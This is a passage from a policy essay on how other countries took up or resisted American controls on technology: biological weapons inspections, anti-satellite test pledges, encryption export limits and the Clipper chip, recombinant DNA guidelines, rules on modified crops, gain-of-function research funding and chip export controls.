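American secrecy and deception may have made the renunciation harder to believe. Since 1965 the FBI and the US Army had fed the Soviet Union false information about American chemical and biological weapons. After Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to suggest that the United States was secretly continuing its biological programme. The White House learned of this only in early 1971 and stopped it by the middle of the year. After interviewing former Soviet officials and scientists, Leitenberg concluded that the deception did not influence the Soviet decision. Even so, Osgood's method requires the rival to believe the first step, and the FBI and the Army were giving the Soviet Union reason to doubt Nixon's.

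The programme stayed hidden because biological weapons laboratories look much like medical ones. Scientists detected illegal CFC production by sampling the air, but no similar test could reveal what a Soviet laboratory was growing. In October 1989 the director of one of the main research institutes defected to Britain and described the work. Over the next two years, American and British leaders and officials raised the matter with the Soviet government as many as fifteen times. Mikhail Gorbachev, who knew about the programme, repeatedly denied that it existed.

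President Boris Yeltsin admitted under American pressure in 1992 that the programme existed. That September, Russia promised the United States and Britain access to its military biological sites. Russian negotiators then stalled until the talks ended in 1996. In 2014, Leitenberg wrote that the three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders.

### The inspection protocol that failed in 2001

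In 1995 members of the convention began negotiating a protocol that would add declarations and visits to biological facilities. By 2001 the chairman had produced a 218-page compromise text, and most participating governments were willing to base a final agreement on it. On 25 July the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told them that the United States could not support it "even with changes".

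He gave the reasons in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001). Inspectors can check compliance with the chemical weapons treaty because only a limited number of plants make the necessary ingredients, and those plants have recognisable equipment. But almost any sizeable biological facility could be turned to weapons work. The United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, perhaps tens of thousands, and they often changed. Inspectors could visit only a nearly random sample, mostly in countries that were unlikely to cheat. They might also learn American companies' trade secrets or details of the country's defences against biological attack.

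Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that the United States was the only country at the session that did not support the protocol text, and the talks collapsed. Secretary of State Colin Powell said the previous administration would probably have reached the same conclusion. But Elisa Harris, who had coordinated that administration's policy on biological weapons, said it would have embraced the protocol.

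The protocol might have failed even with American support. Some governments wanted it to end export controls on biotechnology, which the United States and its allies insisted on keeping. Mahley's technical argument was also strong, because a state could have hidden a weapons programme in a facility it did not have to declare. But his concern about protecting secrets resembled the Soviet position of 1960, when the United States was demanding inspections.

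### The 2022 pledge on anti-satellite tests

In April 2022 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would not conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles. These missiles fly up from the Earth and hit a satellite, scattering debris that can damage other spacecraft. The pledge required little change, since the United States had not destroyed a satellite with a missile since 2008 (Lowy Institute, *Golden Dome*). *Destructive Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) also argues that such tests achieve little.

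Canada made the same pledge in May. New Zealand, Germany, Japan, Britain, South Korea, Switzerland, Australia and France had followed by early December, according to Breaking Defense's *US call for halting kinetic anti-satellite tests gets boost from UN vote* (2022). On 7 December the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, to call on all states to refrain from these tests, according to its record of *Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing* (2022). Russia and China voted against the resolution and India abstained, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *U.N. Approves Resolution Not to Conduct Destructive ASAT Tests*.

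By October 2023, 37 states had made the pledge, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Direct Ascent Antisatellite Missile Tests*. Only the United States, Russia, China and India had ever shown that they could destroy a satellite in this way, so the other states making the pledge were promising not to do something they had never done. As of late 2026, there is no public sign that Russia, China or India has joined.

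Difficulty of detection does not explain their absence, because other countries can track the debris from a destroyed satellite. A test would be about as hard to hide as a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere. But by 1963 the Soviet Union wanted the ban Kennedy was offering, while Russia now promotes a different rule for space. In October 2026 it proposed that UN members accept legal obligations not to place any weapons in orbit, the state news agency RIA Novosti reported in *Россия предлагает ООН принять обязательства о неразмещении оружия в космосе* (2026).

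The American pledge on missile tests does not cover weapons in orbit. In September 2026 the United States acknowledged that it was already operating some, according to the Singapore broadcaster CNA's *Russia says there is still time to stop an arms race* (2026). Congress has not written the pledge into law, so a president could abandon it without congressional approval.

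## American encryption controls that other states declined to copy

In the 1990s American companies made most of the word processors, databases and other general programs that included encryption, which gave the United States influence over the world's software. The US government limited the strength of the encryption these companies could export. It also wanted other countries to tighten their export controls and help give police a way to read encrypted messages. Its allies agreed with much of this in principle but would not commit to it, and in January 2000 the United States dropped most of its own limits.

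### Why governments feared strong encryption

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s its users were mostly armed forces and governments, and the United States controlled it as a munition, like fighter aircraft. Exporters needed a licence for each sale, which could take months to get, and had to name the customer.

By the 1990s banks and online shops needed encryption too. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, point out that officials could not tell civilian products from military ones by the strength of their encryption, because a large bank transfer needs the same protection as a military secret. Both worked in the computer industry and criticized the controls.

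Police feared that encryption would make wiretaps useless. American officials cited Ramzi Yousef, who had kept plans to blow up airliners in an encrypted file. Intelligence agencies also worried about widespread encryption, even in weak forms, because their equipment has only a fraction of a second to select which intercepted messages to record. An encrypted message stands out when few people use encryption, but once many do, the agencies can no longer tell which messages to keep.

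The strength of encryption depends largely on the length of the key, which is a string of ones and zeros called bits. Someone without the key can try every possible string:

number of possible keys = 2ⁿ, where n is the number of bits

Each bit added to an encryption key doubles the work of finding it by trial and error. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and Diffie and Landau estimate that a personal computer in 1992 could find the right one in about a month. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many, so the same computer would have needed more than 5,000 years. Either search could be faster if the encryption method had a flaw that let an attacker avoid trying every key.

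In 1992 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, agreed to quick export approval for certain products with encryption keys of up to 40 bits. The government's standard for sensitive but unclassified data, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), had used 56-bit keys since 1977.

The export limit also weakened encryption inside the United States, where it was legal to use encryption of any strength. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Making a second, stronger version for Americans would have cost more and shown foreign customers that theirs was weaker, so many companies sold the weak version everywhere.

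### The Clipper chip and the 1996 offer

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a way to give people stronger encryption without shutting out the police. Government engineers had designed a microchip for telephones, called Clipper, and two official custodians would each hold half of a spare key to every chip. This arrangement is called key escrow. The White House's *Public Encryption Management* (1993) explains how it would work:

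1. The chip scrambles a call with a temporary key. Along with the call it sends a locked copy of that key and the chip's serial number, also locked.
2. Police with a court order record the call and unlock the serial number with a key that fits all Clipper chips.
3. They take the serial number and the court order to the two custodians, who hand over their halves of that chip's own key.
4. The combined halves unlock the temporary key, which unscrambles the call.

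Manufacturers did not have to use the Clipper chip, and few customers wanted it. In February 1994 the White House promised to allow exports of products containing it to most countries, but foreign buyers had little reason to choose a telephone when American agencies held copies of its encryption keys.

The administration then proposed key recovery, under which users would leave a spare key with a private company they trusted. The company would release the key to users who lost their own, or to police with legal authority. CIA director John Deutch described export controls as the government's "principal lever" over the industry in a September 1996 memo to the president, published with *Modifications to Encryption Proposal* (Deutch, 1996). The industry wanted products it could sell worldwide, so the government could offer easier exports in return for key recovery. Deutch wrote that the goal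 was "global adoption".

Other officials doubted that the plan would work. The Justice Department did not trust companies to keep their promises and wanted a law that would eventually ban imports of encryption without key recovery. The White House science office warned that the government would find it hard to withdraw permission for 56-bit exports, especially if foreign companies sold similar products. Deutch himself acknowledged that 56-bit encryption without key recovery might become the de facto standard. He had rejected mandatory key recovery because he did not expect legislatures to pass it in the United States or abroad, "notably in Germany and Japan".

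Vice President Al Gore announced the offer on 1 October. According to BIS's *Statement of the Vice President* (1996), companies could export products with 56-bit keys for up to two years if they committed to developing key recovery. If a product already had key recovery, they could export it with keys of any length.

Six weeks later President Clinton removed an obstacle to the controls by exempting encryption from the requirement in American export law that officials consider whether foreign companies sold comparable products. He issued the order on the grounds that American exports could harm national security even if buyers could get the same thing elsewhere.

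| From | Encryption that American companies could readily export |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Keys of up to 40 bits |
| January 1997 | 56 bits, with a promise to develop key recovery; any length with key recovery |
| December 1998 | 56 bits without the promise; stronger products for banks, medical bodies and online merchants in 46 countries |
| January 2000 | Any length for non-government customers, after a government review |

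### An envoy and a set of guidelines

Clinton appointed David Aaron, the American ambassador to the OECD, as a special envoy to win over other governments. According to the *Transcript of a US Presentation given at a US/UK Government Meeting*, American officials told their British counterparts in London in late 1996 or early 1997 that they wanted key recovery to dominate the commercial market, but admitted that the US government could not make it compulsory. They also wanted the OECD's planned guidelines on encryption to recognise a right of "lawful access", which would let governments obtain keys or unscrambled messages under their own laws. They hoped this would help persuade countries such as Japan.

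In January 1997 Aaron told an industry conference that every government he had consulted supported lawful access in principle, but that nearly all of them disliked the American decision to release 56-bit products. Several also criticised the lack of controls inside the United States, and many suspected the real aim was to help American companies. Aaron was urging his audience to build key recovery products, so he had a reason to stress the agreement. His account of the complaints is stronger evidence, because they did not help his case. He was asking allies to support a system the United States had not required of its own citizens, just after it had relaxed its export limits.

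State Department records give a less flattering picture of Aaron's travels. *U.S. crypto czar's travel records revealed* (McCullagh, 1998), which relayed a privacy group's newsletter, reported that the Japanese government asked to keep its meetings with him secret. The American embassy in Tokyo suggested that he and his delegation take the airport bus.

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council concerning Guidelines for Cryptography Policy*, adopted on 27 March 1997, is not binding and did not endorse key escrow or key recovery. It says that national policies "may allow lawful access", but that this does not imply that governments "should, or should not" pass laws to provide it. Its other principles favour users' freedom to choose their encryption and leave its development to the market.

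Marc Rotenberg, a privacy campaigner who advised the OECD, said its members had explicitly rejected the American proposal. The OECD's wording is more neutral, but it gave the United States little help in persuading other countries. Stewart Baker, a former NSA official on the American delegation, said in a press report reposted by Young (1997) that the United States had probably done better at "raising consciousness" than at getting an endorsement. The campaign survey *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999) found that few countries had strong controls on the domestic use of encryption.

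### A late success at Wassenaar

The United States did better with export controls. During the Cold War, it and its allies coordinated them through a committee called COCOM. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a looser group whose 33 members included former Soviet-bloc countries, later replaced it. Members agreed on a list of goods to control that included encryption but exempted mass-market software with keys of any length. Companies in member countries could therefore sell strong encryption abroad if they sold it as mass-market software.

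On 3 December 1998 the members closed most of this gap. They lifted controls on all products with keys of up to 56 bits and agreed to control mass-market products with keys above 64 bits. In the USIS Washington File's *U.S. Praises Encryption Controls Decision* (1998), the Commerce Department welcomed the end of a "significant loophole" after two years of American effort. In the IAB's *1998 Statements on Cryptography* (1998), two bodies that oversee internet standards deplored the change.

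The German economics ministry presented the same agreement as a relaxation of controls. Its press release, translated in *German Government Declares Victory over US at Wassenaar* (Kuner, 1998), said that "certain states" had failed to win special treatment for key recovery. The 64-bit limit would expire after two years unless the members agreed to renew it, and the rules for public-domain software had not changed.

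Both governments described the agreement accurately, but the parts Germany stressed made it weak. It obliged members to require licences for strong mass-market encryption, but each government decided which licences to grant, so a country that wanted to help its exporters could approve every application. Many customers also now expected 128-bit keys, which required hardly any more resources to use than shorter ones.

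European governments soon had another reason to want strong encryption. A report for the European Parliament in April 1999 described Echelon, an eavesdropping network run mainly by the United States and Britain that targeted commercial satellites and other communications. Many Europeans concluded that its purpose was to spy on their companies. The US government denied passing secrets to American businesses, but Diffie and Landau argue that the affair united European countries whose encryption policies had been very different.

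The United States then abandoned the limits it had just persuaded others to accept. By September 1999, a bill to loosen the controls had passed five committees of the House of Representatives. Gore was running for president and needed support from Silicon Valley, and the armed forces wanted to buy ordinary commercial software with good security. On 16 September, Gore announced that key length would no longer determine whether most encryption products could be exported. The new rules took effect on 14 January 2000, thirteen months after the Wassenaar agreement.

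In June the EU announced that it would end controls on encryption exports among its members and to close partners, including the United States. The Clinton administration followed in July, adopting similar terms so that American companies could compete.

### Sellers who gained from the American rule

American companies had warned for years that foreign competitors would take their customers. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues looked for those competitors in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (1999), a George Washington University survey that updated a database a security company had kept from 1993 to 1997. Over three weeks, they searched the web, buyers' guides and trade magazines, and asked for information on specialist mailing lists.

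The researchers found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 products from 29 countries in December 1997. Britain made the most, with 139, followed by Germany with 104. At least 167 of the 805 products used methods stronger than DES. About 512 foreign companies in at least 67 countries made or distributed encryption products. Some of the researchers had obtained foreign products over the years and judged them about as good as American ones on average.

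Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry-backed group that opposed the controls, paid for part of the survey. The totals include weak products, and the team may have found products in 1999 that the earlier survey missed. The older database listed 963 American products, more than the rest of the world combined. Above all, the survey counted products, not sales, so the totals show that buyers had alternatives but not how many chose them.

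The individual companies in the survey are better evidence that buyers were switching. Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, entered online banking by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in American web browsers. A US presidential advisory group reported in 1998 that Brokat had half of the European market for internet banking software. Encryption brought in no more than a tenth of its revenue, so the American export limit had helped it win a lot of other business. The Finnish company Data Fellows listed NASA and the US Air Force among its customers.

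Foreign companies used the American rules in their advertising. A British company called American export products "crippled", and Utimaco of Germany guaranteed that no government required it to deposit its customers' keys. An Estonian company promised "no backdoors". If their governments had copied the American policy, these companies would have lost a selling point. Simmons's theory predicts that other governments would refuse to copy the American restriction, because it raised the profits of companies in countries without it.

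The United States also had no useful threat to make. It had pressed other countries over fishing by closing its market to their catch, but its leverage in encryption came from controlling supply. Withholding American encryption from a country that refused to cooperate would only have helped that country's producers. Some American companies bought or financed encryption firms abroad and left the work there, where export rules were looser.

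Software was also much harder to stop at a border than a reactor or a tanker. In the early 1990s the American programmer Philip Zimmermann wrote PGP, an email encryption program with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. A federal grand jury investigated for more than a year before dropping the case. MIT Press published the program's code as a book, in an easily scanned typeface, and the government did not try to stop it. Anyone abroad could then type or scan the code and make unlimited copies that no inspector could trace, a problem that recurs with open-weight AI models.

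### What the controls achieved

The government had evidence that the controls cost American companies less than the companies claimed. In July 1996 William Reinsch, a senior Commerce Department official, told the Senate about a study by his department and the NSA. *New Directions in Commercial Encryption Policy* (Reinsch 1996) explained that the controls had so far had little effect on sales of general software, because buyers chose programs such as word processors for their main function and had few foreign alternatives. The NSA also tested 28 foreign encryption programs. The published study warned that some foreign products might be less secure than advertised, and that buyers could not tell.

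The study found more damage in specialised security software. Makers of these products could not sell a weak version abroad, because customers bought them for their security, so many sold only to Americans. However, the evidence on cost was limited, as only 36 of the about 200 companies that officials sent a questionnaire to replied. The study was also three years older than the university survey, and online commerce had grown quickly in those years.

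Diffie and Landau concede that American export controls kept encryption from spreading widely for forty of the fifty years they cover. The policy met little resistance for most of that time because few businesses wanted encryption. Even in the 1990s, when the policy was harder to sustain, it kept strong encryption out of many widely used programs for several years, because companies built weak encryption into products for every market. That probably helped eavesdroppers more than any foreign law did. The amount of intelligence it produced is secret, so outsiders cannot weigh the benefit against the lost sales and the poorer security of ordinary users.

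The government's larger claims are less convincing. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000) maintained that the controls could be very effective because only a small number of countries, generally friendly ones, could make highly sophisticated encryption. But many of the American companies' competitors were based in friendly countries, whose governments did not have to refuse the sales that Washington wanted to stop. The United States itself denied only 20 licence applications for encryption exports in the 1999 fiscal year and approved 1,517.

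American intelligence agencies also kept some of the controls they wanted. The January 2000 rule freed sales to private customers, but exporters still needed licences for many sales to foreign governments, and equipment for protecting large communications networks did not qualify for the easier terms given to retail products. Diffie and Landau identify national communications systems as the main target of American eavesdropping. In October 2000, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* removed the distinction between government and private customers for the EU and eight other countries, but kept it for the rest of the world.

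## Genetic engineering rules that were copied, split or ignored

Other governments had little to gain from copying American encryption controls. But twenty years earlier, many had readily adopted genetic engineering safety rules similar to the American ones, without a treaty or a trade threat. Once companies began selling genetically modified crops, however, the United States and the EU wrote incompatible rules, and exporting countries had to choose between them. Since 2014 the United States has restricted its funding for experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, but this gives it little control over laboratories that take no American money.

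### Asilomar and the 1976 guidelines

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists make by joining pieces from different species. They typically insert a gene from one organism into a bacterium, which copies the gene each time it divides. Researchers first reported the technique in 1972, and within a year some feared they might accidentally turn a harmless bacterium into one that spreads disease.

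In 1974 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, asked scientists worldwide to put off certain experiments until they understood the risks better. It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, to write safety guidelines. In February 1975, 150 people from 15 countries met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They recommended going ahead with most experiments under suitable precautions, as Talbot (1983) recounts in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*.

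The guidelines NIH issued in June 1976 were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, according to the official notice, *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, each adding to the one before.

| Level | What the laboratory needed |
|---|---|
| P1 | The ordinary practices of a hospital microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | Biological safety cabinets for certain operations |
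| P3 | Air that flows inward through the whole laboratory |
| P4 | Airtight cabinets that scientists reach into through glove ports, with further barriers around them |

The guidelines also required biological containment, which meant using organisms that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. Most researchers worked with K-12, a harmless laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli*. Riskier experiments required versions of K-12 that scientists had weakened further, for example by making them sensitive to sunlight or dependent on nutrients that are scarce in nature. NIH set a level of physical and biological containment for each type of experiment and prohibited a few types.

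NIH could not regulate laboratories in general, so it made compliance with its guidelines a condition of its grants. Other federal agencies soon did the same for the research they funded. Congress considered extending the rules to private companies, and Talbot counts 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 alone. Scientists lobbied against them, and none reached the floor of the House or Senate. Most companies chose to comply anyway, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982).

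Companies and universities had reason to want one national standard. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month halt to all P3 and P4 work at Harvard and MIT. It then allowed the work under the NIH guidelines, with a few additions. Donald Fredrickson, then the NIH director, considered "Balkanization" of the rules among states and cities one of the most serious threats of the period (Fredrickson, *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*).

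### Why other countries adopted similar rules

Britain developed its own rules rather than simply copying those of the United States. In August 1975, ten months before NIH issued its guidelines, the British government set up a working party to write a code of practice, according to Hansard (1976). It then created a Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group to examine laboratories' proposals and advise on precautions. Fredrickson contrasts the long American code with the British approach, which set minimum rules and let them develop case by case. From 1978 Britain also required private laboratories to notify the authorities of their work, which the United States never did.

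West Germany and Japan wrote guidelines close to the American ones. Fredrickson took NIH's proposed revisions with him to China in June 1978. Australia was still issuing guidelines for small-scale work in December 1989, as Thorley notes in *A Survey of Biotechnology Regulations Applied to Contained Use*. The OECD's 1986 *Recommendation of the Council* on recombinant DNA, which was also non-binding, asked members to use low-risk organisms in industry wherever possible and to match any extra containment to the risk.

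These rules were easy for governments to adopt. A government that already paid its biologists could attach conditions to their grants without passing a law. Many laboratories already met the P1 standard, and hardly any companies yet had products to protect. Scientists wanted rules because they had agreed to stop some experiments and needed an accepted way to start again. Haas's argument about networks of experts fits this case well, though it explains only part of the ozone agreement. American influence is hard to measure here because British and American officials were listening to many of the same scientists.

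The guidelines did delay some researchers. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to clone the human insulin gene needed a P4 laboratory and flew to Porton Down, a British military research site, to use one.

Compliance then became easier. In June 1977 experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn the E. coli strain K-12 into a pathogen. NIH lowered many containment levels in December 1978. In July 1981 it exempted K-12 research, which made up about four-fifths of all recombinant DNA studies. Britain relaxed its rules over the same period. When Talbot wrote in 1983, nobody had demonstrated a hazard.

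NIH's first version was too hard to change because it included no procedure for revision, an omission Fredrickson regretted. The rules barely changed for two and a half years while the science moved on. The 1978 version let anyone propose an amendment, which NIH had to publish at least 30 days before an open committee meeting. After that, NIH amended the guidelines about every three months. It now plans to replace them entirely. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes a policy that would cover all biohazards and reduce paperwork for low-risk research.

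In June 1982 the NIH committee decided not to add a ban on using recombinant DNA to make biological weapons, because the Biological Weapons Convention already prohibited them. Soviet laboratories were secretly doing this work. Voluntary guidelines, which had spread among scientists who published their results and wanted the public's trust, could not constrain a hidden military programme.

### The transatlantic split over modified crops

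In 1986 the American government decided that existing laws were enough to regulate the products of genetic engineering. The Food and Drug Administration announced in 1992 that it would generally treat food from modified crops like any other food. The European Community instead adopted a directive in 1990 that required official approval for each genetically modified organism before anyone could release it into the environment or sell it, and any member state could object.

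The difference began to matter in 1996, when American farmers started planting modified soya and maize on a large scale. That March the British government admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably spread to people, after years of assuring them that beef was safe. Many Europeans were then unwilling to trust official assurances about a new kind of food.

After October 1998 the EU approved no new modified crops for more than five years. Enough governments withheld their votes to stop approvals, although no law imposed a moratorium. In June 1999 five of them, including France and Italy, declared that they would block approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing. The EU adopted those rules in 2003 and approved a modified sweetcorn for import in May 2004.

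By then modified varieties covered more than four-fifths of American soya fields and almost half of maize fields. Grain from many American farms mixes in the same silos and ships, so selling unmodified grain to Europe meant building a separate supply chain. European farmers had planted hardly any modified crops and lost little from the restrictions. Drezner uses the split as his example of rival standards because adjusting was so costly for the Americans.

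The EU was less strict where strict rules would have been expensive for Europeans. Its livestock farmers depended on imported soya, much of it genetically modified. The EU had approved the main modified variety in 1996 and kept importing it throughout the moratorium. It still does not require a label on meat or milk from animals that ate modified feed.

The United States, Canada and Argentina brought a complaint against the EU to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. In September 2006 a WTO panel found that the EU had unduly delayed its approvals, and that six member states had banned approved products without a proper risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether modified crops were safe or question the EU's right to require approval, so the EU kept its system. The EU had already started approving products again in 2004, so the ruling changed little. Since 2015 member states have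 been able to ban the cultivation of approved crops without showing that they are dangerous, and more than half have done so.

In January 2000, governments wrote the EU's cautious approach into a treaty, the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, which covers trade in living modified organisms. An importing country must receive notice before the first shipment of modified seed for planting, and it can refuse the shipment even if the scientific evidence of harm is uncertain. The United States and other grain exporters won easier terms for crops meant for food, animal feed or processing. Shippers of these crops mainly have to declare that a cargo "may contain" modified organisms.

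More than 170 parties have joined the Cartagena Protocol, including the EU, China, India and Brazil. The United States cannot join because it has never ratified the parent treaty, the Convention on Biological Diversity. Argentina, Australia and Canada have also stayed out. Unlike the Montreal Protocol, the Cartagena Protocol does not ban trade with non-members, so American exporters can still sell to members if they meet each country's import rules. The treaty therefore spread the European approach widely without giving the United States, the largest exporter, a strong reason to accept it.

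### How exporting countries chose

Argentina tried to satisfy both markets. It approved modified soya in 1996, the same year as the EU, and soon almost all the soya its farmers grew was modified. From the late 1990s it held back varieties of modified maize that the EU had not approved, though it later joined the American complaint at the WTO. Its attention shifted to China as China became the main buyer of soya. In 2015 Argentina approved a drought-tolerant variety of soya but did not allow its sale until China accepted it in 2022.

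Brazil at first stayed closer to the European rule. From 1998 its courts blocked modified soya, and some Brazilian exporters earned a higher price in Europe for unmodified beans. But farmers in the south smuggled in modified seed from Argentina because it made weeds cheaper to control. The government could not stop them and legalised their harvest in 2003.

The choice was hardest for poor countries. During a food crisis in 2002, Zambia refused American maize that might have been genetically modified. Its government cited health risks, but it also feared that farmers would plant some of the grain and endanger exports to Europe. Several of its neighbours accepted the maize once it had been milled, which prevented farmers from planting it.

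Foreign buyers could influence what Americans planted. The United States exports about half its wheat, and in 2004 the American company Monsanto shelved its modified wheat after farmers warned that customers in Europe and Japan would not buy it. American soya farmers did not have this worry because the EU was buying modified soya for feed. The EU's importance as a buyer of the particular crop therefore explains these decisions better than its overall size.

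The two sides have recently moved closer on gene editing, a newer set of methods that can change DNA at a chosen point without adding genes from another species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the existing EU law on modified organisms covered gene-edited plants. A new regulation became law in July 2026 and will apply from July 2028. The *Implementation Strategy for Regulation (EU) 2026/1388* explains that plants equivalent to natural or conventionally bred ones will be exempt from the older law once officials verify their status. The exemption also covers imports, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke.

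The European Commission justifies the change on the grounds that the EU wrote its 2001 law before these techniques existed. The law was also hard to enforce, since a laboratory often cannot tell a small edit from a natural mutation. Argentina had made a similar distinction in 2015, and Brazil and Japan had followed. But most of the modified maize and soya in world trade still needs full EU approval because it contains genes from other species.

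### American limits on pathogen research

In 2011 two NIH-funded teams, in Rotterdam and Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters of such "gain-of-function" experiments hoped to learn which natural mutations to watch for, while critics feared that an altered virus would escape and start a pandemic.

In October 2014, after several safety failures at federal laboratories, the US government paused new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. In December 2017 it replaced the pause with a policy of reviewing risky projects before funding them. A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered his science office to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). The order, the White House's *Improving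 the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, also called for guidance on suspending federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime.

The new policy came out on 28 July 2026, almost eleven months late. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for experiments that seek, or seriously risk, any of seven outcomes if the results could greatly harm society. The outcomes include making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it resist treatment and recreating an extinct one. An independent body must review proposals that might fall under the ban. The ban does not cover purely computational work unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern.

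By mid-November 2026 the suspension was in force, but NIH had not yet implemented the permanent system. Previously identified projects stay paused until it does, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The policy gave funding agencies until 17 November to issue guidance. Harvard Medical School's tracker of research rules, *Immediate*, still listed NIH's guidance as awaited in an edition whose latest entry is from 16 November. Universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees.

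The Chinese news site Huxiu (2026) reported that the suspension had stopped 40 projects, about half of them related to tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. It quoted Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter oversight, as saying that the policy could prove too loose or too strict. His concern is reasonable, because researchers must judge for themselves whether an experiment could have "significant negative societal consequences", whereas the 1976 guidelines specified which safety cabinet to use.

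### Why a funding rule has little reach

The government acknowledges in a footnote to the policy that it needs new legislation to stop all such research in the United States. Institutions that receive federal money must report risky work that others fund, but laboratories with no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. A separate American law controls who may possess listed pathogens. Canada goes further and has since 2015 required a licence for work with most human pathogens, regardless of who funds it.

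The rule has some effect abroad, because foreign laboratories that want American grants must meet American safety standards. But the policy also bans grants for research in countries of concern, such as China, so laboratories there have no American grants to lose by ignoring the conditions. Such conditions had proved hard to enforce even before the ban. NIH money had reached the Wuhan Institute of Virology through an American organisation, and after the Covid-19 pandemic began, NIH asked for the institute's laboratory notebooks. The institute did not provide them, even after the US government barred it from federal funding for ten years in 2023.

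Outsiders also struggle to tell what a laboratory is doing, as Mahley argued when he rejected inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention. The American policy therefore relies on researchers to declare whether their work is dangerous, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that it is not. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The policy also makes compliance material to government payments under the False Claims Act, a fraud law that lets insiders sue on the government's behalf and share in the money recovered. This may catch some violations at American universities, but it provides no way to check on a foreign government's laboratory.

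American rules on pathogen research have had some influence abroad. Carrie Wolinetz, a former NIH official, told the Senate that the US approach "informs the approach of many other governments" (Wolinetz 2024). She was describing the earlier system of review, which is easier to adopt than a ban. The 2026 policy encourages all countries to end dangerous gain-of-function research, without offering rewards or threatening penalties. It also covers the creation of "mirror life", microbes built from mirror images of natural molecules. According to Huxiu, no government had passed a law against that research by September 2026.

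The United States has more leverage when it controls what researchers buy. Under guidance that NIH issued in November 2026, grant recipients must, starting by July 2027, buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that follow a national policy on screening orders for the genetic material of dangerous pathogens. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, points out that this requirement also leaves out researchers without federal funding, and it urges Congress to close the gap. But a DNA supplier that has to screen orders from American universities may find it easiest to screen every order, including those from abroad.

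## American chip export controls and the allies who joined them

In October 2022 the United States stopped most sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies build machines that American companies do not, agreed to similar controls within four months. China spent more on its own chip industry and restricted exports of minerals that foreign manufacturers need.

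### Why so few companies matter

Training an AI model is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Many of the multiplications are independent, so a chip that does thousands at once finishes far sooner than an ordinary processor. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of these chips running for weeks or months. The chips constantly exchange results, so fast links between them matter too.

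The American company Nvidia designs most of these chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes them. TSMC uses lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon with light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The think tank CSIS, in *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, reports that Dutch and Japanese companies together had more than 99 per cent of the world market for the main lithography machines in 2019. American companies lead in other equipment, such as machines that etch silicon or inspect it for faults. A Chinese chipmaker therefore needs suppliers in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to make advanced chips.

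### The October 2022 rule and its reach abroad

On 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which had run the encryption controls under an earlier name, announced a rule requiring exporters to get a licence to sell China advanced chips or the equipment to make them. BIS would normally refuse licences for Chinese-owned factories that made logic chips, which do calculations, of the 16-nanometre generation or newer. It set similar limits for memory chips. American citizens and companies also needed a licence to help such factories, according to the bureau's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022).

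BIS defined an advanced chip by two measurements, and a chip needed a licence only if it reached both limits:

processing performance = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation ≥ 4,800

rate of data transfer to other chips ≥ 600 gigabytes per second

Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 4,992 when 312 is multiplied by 16, and transfers 600 gigabytes per second to and from other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, the same chip with slower links to other chips. BIS later concluded that such chips could train AI models almost as well, and in October 2023 it dropped data transfer speed from its criteria, so slower links no longer exempted a chip.

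| Nvidia chip | Processing performance | Data transfer (gigabytes per second) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Until autumn 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Until October 2023 |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | Until October 2023 |
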